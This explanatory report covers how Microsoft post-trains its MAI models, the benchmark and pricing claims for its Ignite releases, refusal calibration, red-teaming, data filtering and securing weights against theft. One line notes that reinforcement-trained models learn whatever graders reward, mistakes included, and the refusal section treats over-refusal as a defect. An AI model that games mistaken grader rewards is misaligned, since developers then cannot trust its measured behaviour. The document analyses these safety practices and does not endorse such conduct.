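Before Microsoft can release a model built on MAI-Base-2, it has to teach the model to answer questions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. The training of MAI-Thinking-1 is the best guide to that work.

### How MAI-Base-1 became MAI-Thinking-1

*mai 1*, a set of technical notes on Microsoft's models, divides the training of MAI-Base-1 into five steps, starting with the main run. Mid-training came next. It emphasized science, mathematics and code, and added about 12% to the tokens of the main run. By the end of all five steps, the model could take in 256,000 tokens at once, or about 600 pages by Microsoft AI's count. The same proportion of mid-training for MAI-Base-2 would be about 6 trillion tokens, which would take four and a half days at the speed of the main run, plus some extra time for attention over long sequences.

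Reinforcement learning came next. Microsoft AI started it without showing the model any examples of written-out reasoning, so useful ways of reasoning had to emerge from feedback on the model's own attempts. In a common form of the method, the model attempts each task several times, and the training program gives each attempt a weight:

weight = score − average score of all attempts at the task

Training makes an attempt's tokens more probable if its weight is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so the successes get a weight of 0.75 and the failures get −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task.

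This is one reason a better base model helps. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, while a model that solves it 5% of the time has a 34% chance. So MAI-Base-2 may be able to learn from tasks that were too hard for its predecessor. Each attempt will take more compute, though, because MAI-Base-2 has 2.3 times as many active parameters.

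Microsoft AI describes MAI-Thinking-1's progress as log-linear over thousands of steps, meaning the score rises by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubles. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds three points, the next three points take another 2,000 steps, and the three after that take 4,000 more. Long runs are therefore necessary, and much of the engineering went into keeping them stable.

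Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It trained the programming model in copies of real software projects, where the model read code, edited files, ran tests and corrected its mistakes. The project's own tests graded the result. The company made these environments deterministic, so the same change always gets the same grade.

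It then consolidated the specialists into a single model. The usual technique is distillation, which Microsoft allows between its own models, with the specialists as teachers and the final model as their student. For each token, the student's loss is

−Σ q(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, q is the teacher's probability for it and p the student's. In pre-training, q would be 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all others. A teacher's probabilities contain more information than that, and far more than one pass or fail at the end of a long attempt, so a student can learn quickly what took its teachers thousands of steps. The difficulty is that teachers can disagree. A specialist in programming may comply with a request that a specialist in safety would refuse, and the developer has to decide which of them the student should follow.

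In June 2026, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. It also scored 97.0% and 94.5% on the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems. Microsoft AI said the model matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. But the company took rival models' scores from their developers' documents, and results on such tests depend on the tools and time a model gets, so small differences mean little.

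Microsoft AI and its partner Surge also ran a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, in which Surge's professional raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. With that many tasks, chance alone would rarely move the result more than about three percentage points from an even split.

### The models released at Ignite

On 17 November 2026, Microsoft announced seven more models at its Ignite conference. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) presents them mainly as cheap alternatives to the leading models. They include MAI Code 2 and the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash for programming, MAI Cyber 2 Flash for security, MAI Image 2.7 for pictures and MAI Realtime 1 for spoken conversation. The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026) also lists transcription. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at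 Ignite 2026* (2026) counts Decision 1.1, which makes quick choices inside other software, among the seven, but Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, treats it separately from the MAI family.

Microsoft's best-known claim from the launch is that MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. Aleinikov (2026), in *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review*, gives the scores behind it:

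| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Cost per task | $0.31 | $6.31 |

Microsoft's model wins on two benchmarks but loses by 14.4 points on SWE-Atlas, so a customer whose work resembles that benchmark would notice a much bigger gap than the 4% average. Microsoft says it has not yet tuned the model for fundamental scientific research or for agents that work alone for very long periods, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026).

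Microsoft also calculated the cost at half price, an offer that ends on 17 May 2027. At the full rate of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a task would cost about $0.62, or 10% of the figure for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 64.1%, and 吴 (2026), in *微软编程 AI 模型*, puts its cost at $0.761 per task. Microsoft's model costs 41% as much during the offer and would cost 81% as much afterwards if OpenAI's price stayed the same.

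MAI Code 2 Flash may be better value than the larger MAI Code 2. It averaged 61.0% on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas, compared with 55.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 53.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5, at a promotional cost of $0.052 per task. MAI Code 2 averaged 67.0% on the same three benchmarks, based on the scores in the table. That is six points higher for roughly six times the cost, though Microsoft averaged the two costs over different sets of tests. Microsoft has adapted the smaller model further into MAI Work Flash, which serves its office software, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026).

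All these results come from Microsoft, which ran the coding tests in its own GitHub Copilot tool. On 19 November, Aleinikov noted that Artificial Analysis had not yet listed MAI Code 2, and TrustList found no independent test of it either.

The results for the security model also call for caution. Microsoft reports that MAI Cyber 2 Flash had a success rate of 92.3% on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can find real software vulnerabilities, and that it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at less than 2% of the cost per task. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026) gives 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a larger model, which used half the reasoning budget. Microsoft left out 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with its training data. On the remaining 813, the difference between the two models is six or seven tasks, which could easily be chance.

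Most of the saving comes from the price Microsoft chose. The company lists MAI Cyber 2 Flash at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, exactly a hundredth of the rival's prices. But customers can't buy the model at that rate, because Microsoft offers it only inside its own security products, where it will start replacing the existing model in mid-December. The low price may reflect real efficiency, but it may also be partly an accounting choice.

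### Whether any of them uses MAI-Base-2

According to Dotson, Microsoft built Decision 1.1 on Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, rather than on its own base model. Google chose the data for Gemma, so Microsoft's assurances about where its MAI training data came from don't automatically cover Decision 1.1.

The other models' connection to MAI-Base-2 is unconfirmed. TrustList's entries on the two coding models and the security model, which summarise Microsoft's own posts, don't record a base model. A 2 in a model's name doesn't establish the connection either, since models with the same number can differ greatly in size. Microsoft launched MAI-Code-1-Flash and MAI-Thinking-1 together in June, but Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* lists the first at 5 billion parameters and the second at 35 billion.

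Microsoft built an earlier security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, on MAI-Thinking-1, as CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026) reported in July, so it descended from MAI-Base-1. Its successor could come from the same family, from MAI-Base-2, or from a smaller network trained separately.

MAI Cyber 2 Flash is probably too cheap to run on the full MAI-Base-2 network. Reading a million tokens with 80 billion active parameters takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. This would cost $0.40 at the cost per FLOP that Magic gives for training on GB200 chips, which is four times the model's list price for input. Lower-precision arithmetic or Microsoft's own Maia 200 chips could close some of the gap, but a smaller network is the simpler explanation. Microsoft could still have used MAI-Base-2 as a teacher for that network. MAI Code 2 is priced high enough that, by the same calculation, it could run on the full network.

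### Teaching a model when to refuse

For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI used a single reward that treated both unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects, weighted by the severity of the possible harm. A model that refuses every doubtful request would be safe, but it would be useless to a doctor asking about overdoses or an engineer investigating an attack.

A simplified calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose that a request has a probability h of being harmful, that complying with a harmful request costs H, and that refusing a legitimate one costs R. Refusal gives the better expected reward when

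h > R / (H + R)

If complying with a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing needlessly, the model should refuse when h exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. A developer who sets H too low for some kind of harm will therefore train the model to take too many risks with it.

Microsoft AI used the same training system for safety as for other abilities. This lets safety training continue as the model becomes more capable. But as usual with reinforcement learning, the model learns whatever the graders reward, including behavior they reward by mistake.

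To look for such failures, Microsoft AI ran internal safety benchmarks and red-teamed the model, which means people deliberately tried to make it misbehave. A benchmark measures how often a model fails on a fixed set of requests. Red-teamers change their requests until something works, so they can find rare failures that a benchmark misses, but their success rate is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. Microsoft AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1 covers tests by its own staff and by independent testers. It describes red-teaming as continuous during development, so that the developers could fix problems before release.

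In July 2026, Microsoft also set up a wider alliance of outside red-teamers. CBINEWS reports that the company's AI red team gave unrestricted grants to 18 university laboratories on six continents and planned a network of specialists in particular attacks, languages and cultures. Outsiders may notice dangers employees overlook, especially in languages few employees speak. But the grants support general research, so they don't guarantee that anyone outside Microsoft will examine the models built on MAI-Base-2 before release.

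The company is also drafting general rules for how its models should behave. In September, while MAI-Base-2 was in training, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) invited comments on a draft Code of Conduct. The company's June announcement had already set out the underlying aim, that models should remain "subordinate technologies under human control" and should not refuse legitimate requests in the name of safety.

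A written code changes a model only if it affects the model's training or the instructions that accompany each conversation. In one common method, people or another model grade responses against the rules during reinforcement learning. Since this happens after pre-training, the code could still shape every product built on MAI-Base-2.

### Safety decisions that belong to pre-training

Some precautions have to come earlier, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, testing for dangerous abilities during the training run, and protecting the parameters from theft. Public information about MAI-Base-2 mostly covers its performance and cost, and it is unclear what Microsoft did in any of these areas.

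The policy rules that Microsoft AI's crawler followed for MAI-Base-1 exclude whole sites, so they would not remove a paper in a respected journal that explained how to make a virus more infectious. Filtering individual documents could remove such a paper, but it would also remove harmless ones. The data for MAI-Base-1 had 2.2 trillion unique tokens of science and engineering, so a filter that wrongly rejected 1% of them would discard 22 billion tokens.

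Filtering has an important advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because someone who obtains the parameters can train the refusals away much more easily than they can restore missing knowledge. Filtering is much less useful for cybersecurity. The ability to find vulnerabilities comes largely from understanding code, which made up more than half of MAI-Base-1's training data, and Microsoft sells models for that purpose.

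Testing a base model for dangerous skills during the run is awkward because it can fail by not answering the questions. Developers can avoid this by giving a checkpoint a short course of post-training, as Magic did to compare its base models on mathematics. They can also watch for the loss at which other models became dangerous. Faisal reported that MAI-Base-2 reached a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's code, just above the 0.8 below which OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity. The last part of the run was therefore a sensible time to test.

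Theft would be most serious before post-training, because a base model has not been trained to refuse anything. At two bytes per parameter, MAI-Base-2 takes up 5.6 terabytes. Copying it would take about 75 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than five days at 100 megabits per second. Strict limits on outgoing traffic can therefore give defenders time to notice a theft, although compressing each parameter to four bits would cut the copying time by three-quarters. Developers also have to protect every checkpoint they keep, since each is another copy that could be stolen.

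### The next releases and MAI-Base-3

The first model built on MAI-Base-2 has no confirmed release date, but the previous generation offers a rough guide. MAI-Base-1's data included books and journals up to March 2026, and MAI-Thinking-1 appeared on 2 June. If the March material was in the main run, which lasted about three weeks, everything after pre-training took at most about ten weeks. Public access came later, with a preview that Microsoft AI announced on 12 August.

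At the same pace, a first model built on MAI-Base-2 would be ready around the end of 2026. This estimate extrapolates from a single case, and the new model is larger and needs more computation per reinforcement learning attempt. Microsoft may also first use it as a teacher for smaller models, which would fit the emphasis on price at Ignite.

Microsoft is preparing MAI-Base-3, but little else about it is public. If the company increased training compute by the same factor as last time, the run would use about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. At the training speed of MAI-Base-2, this would take 16,000 chips almost five months. To finish in about the same time as MAI-Base-2, Microsoft would need many more chips or much better utilisation.
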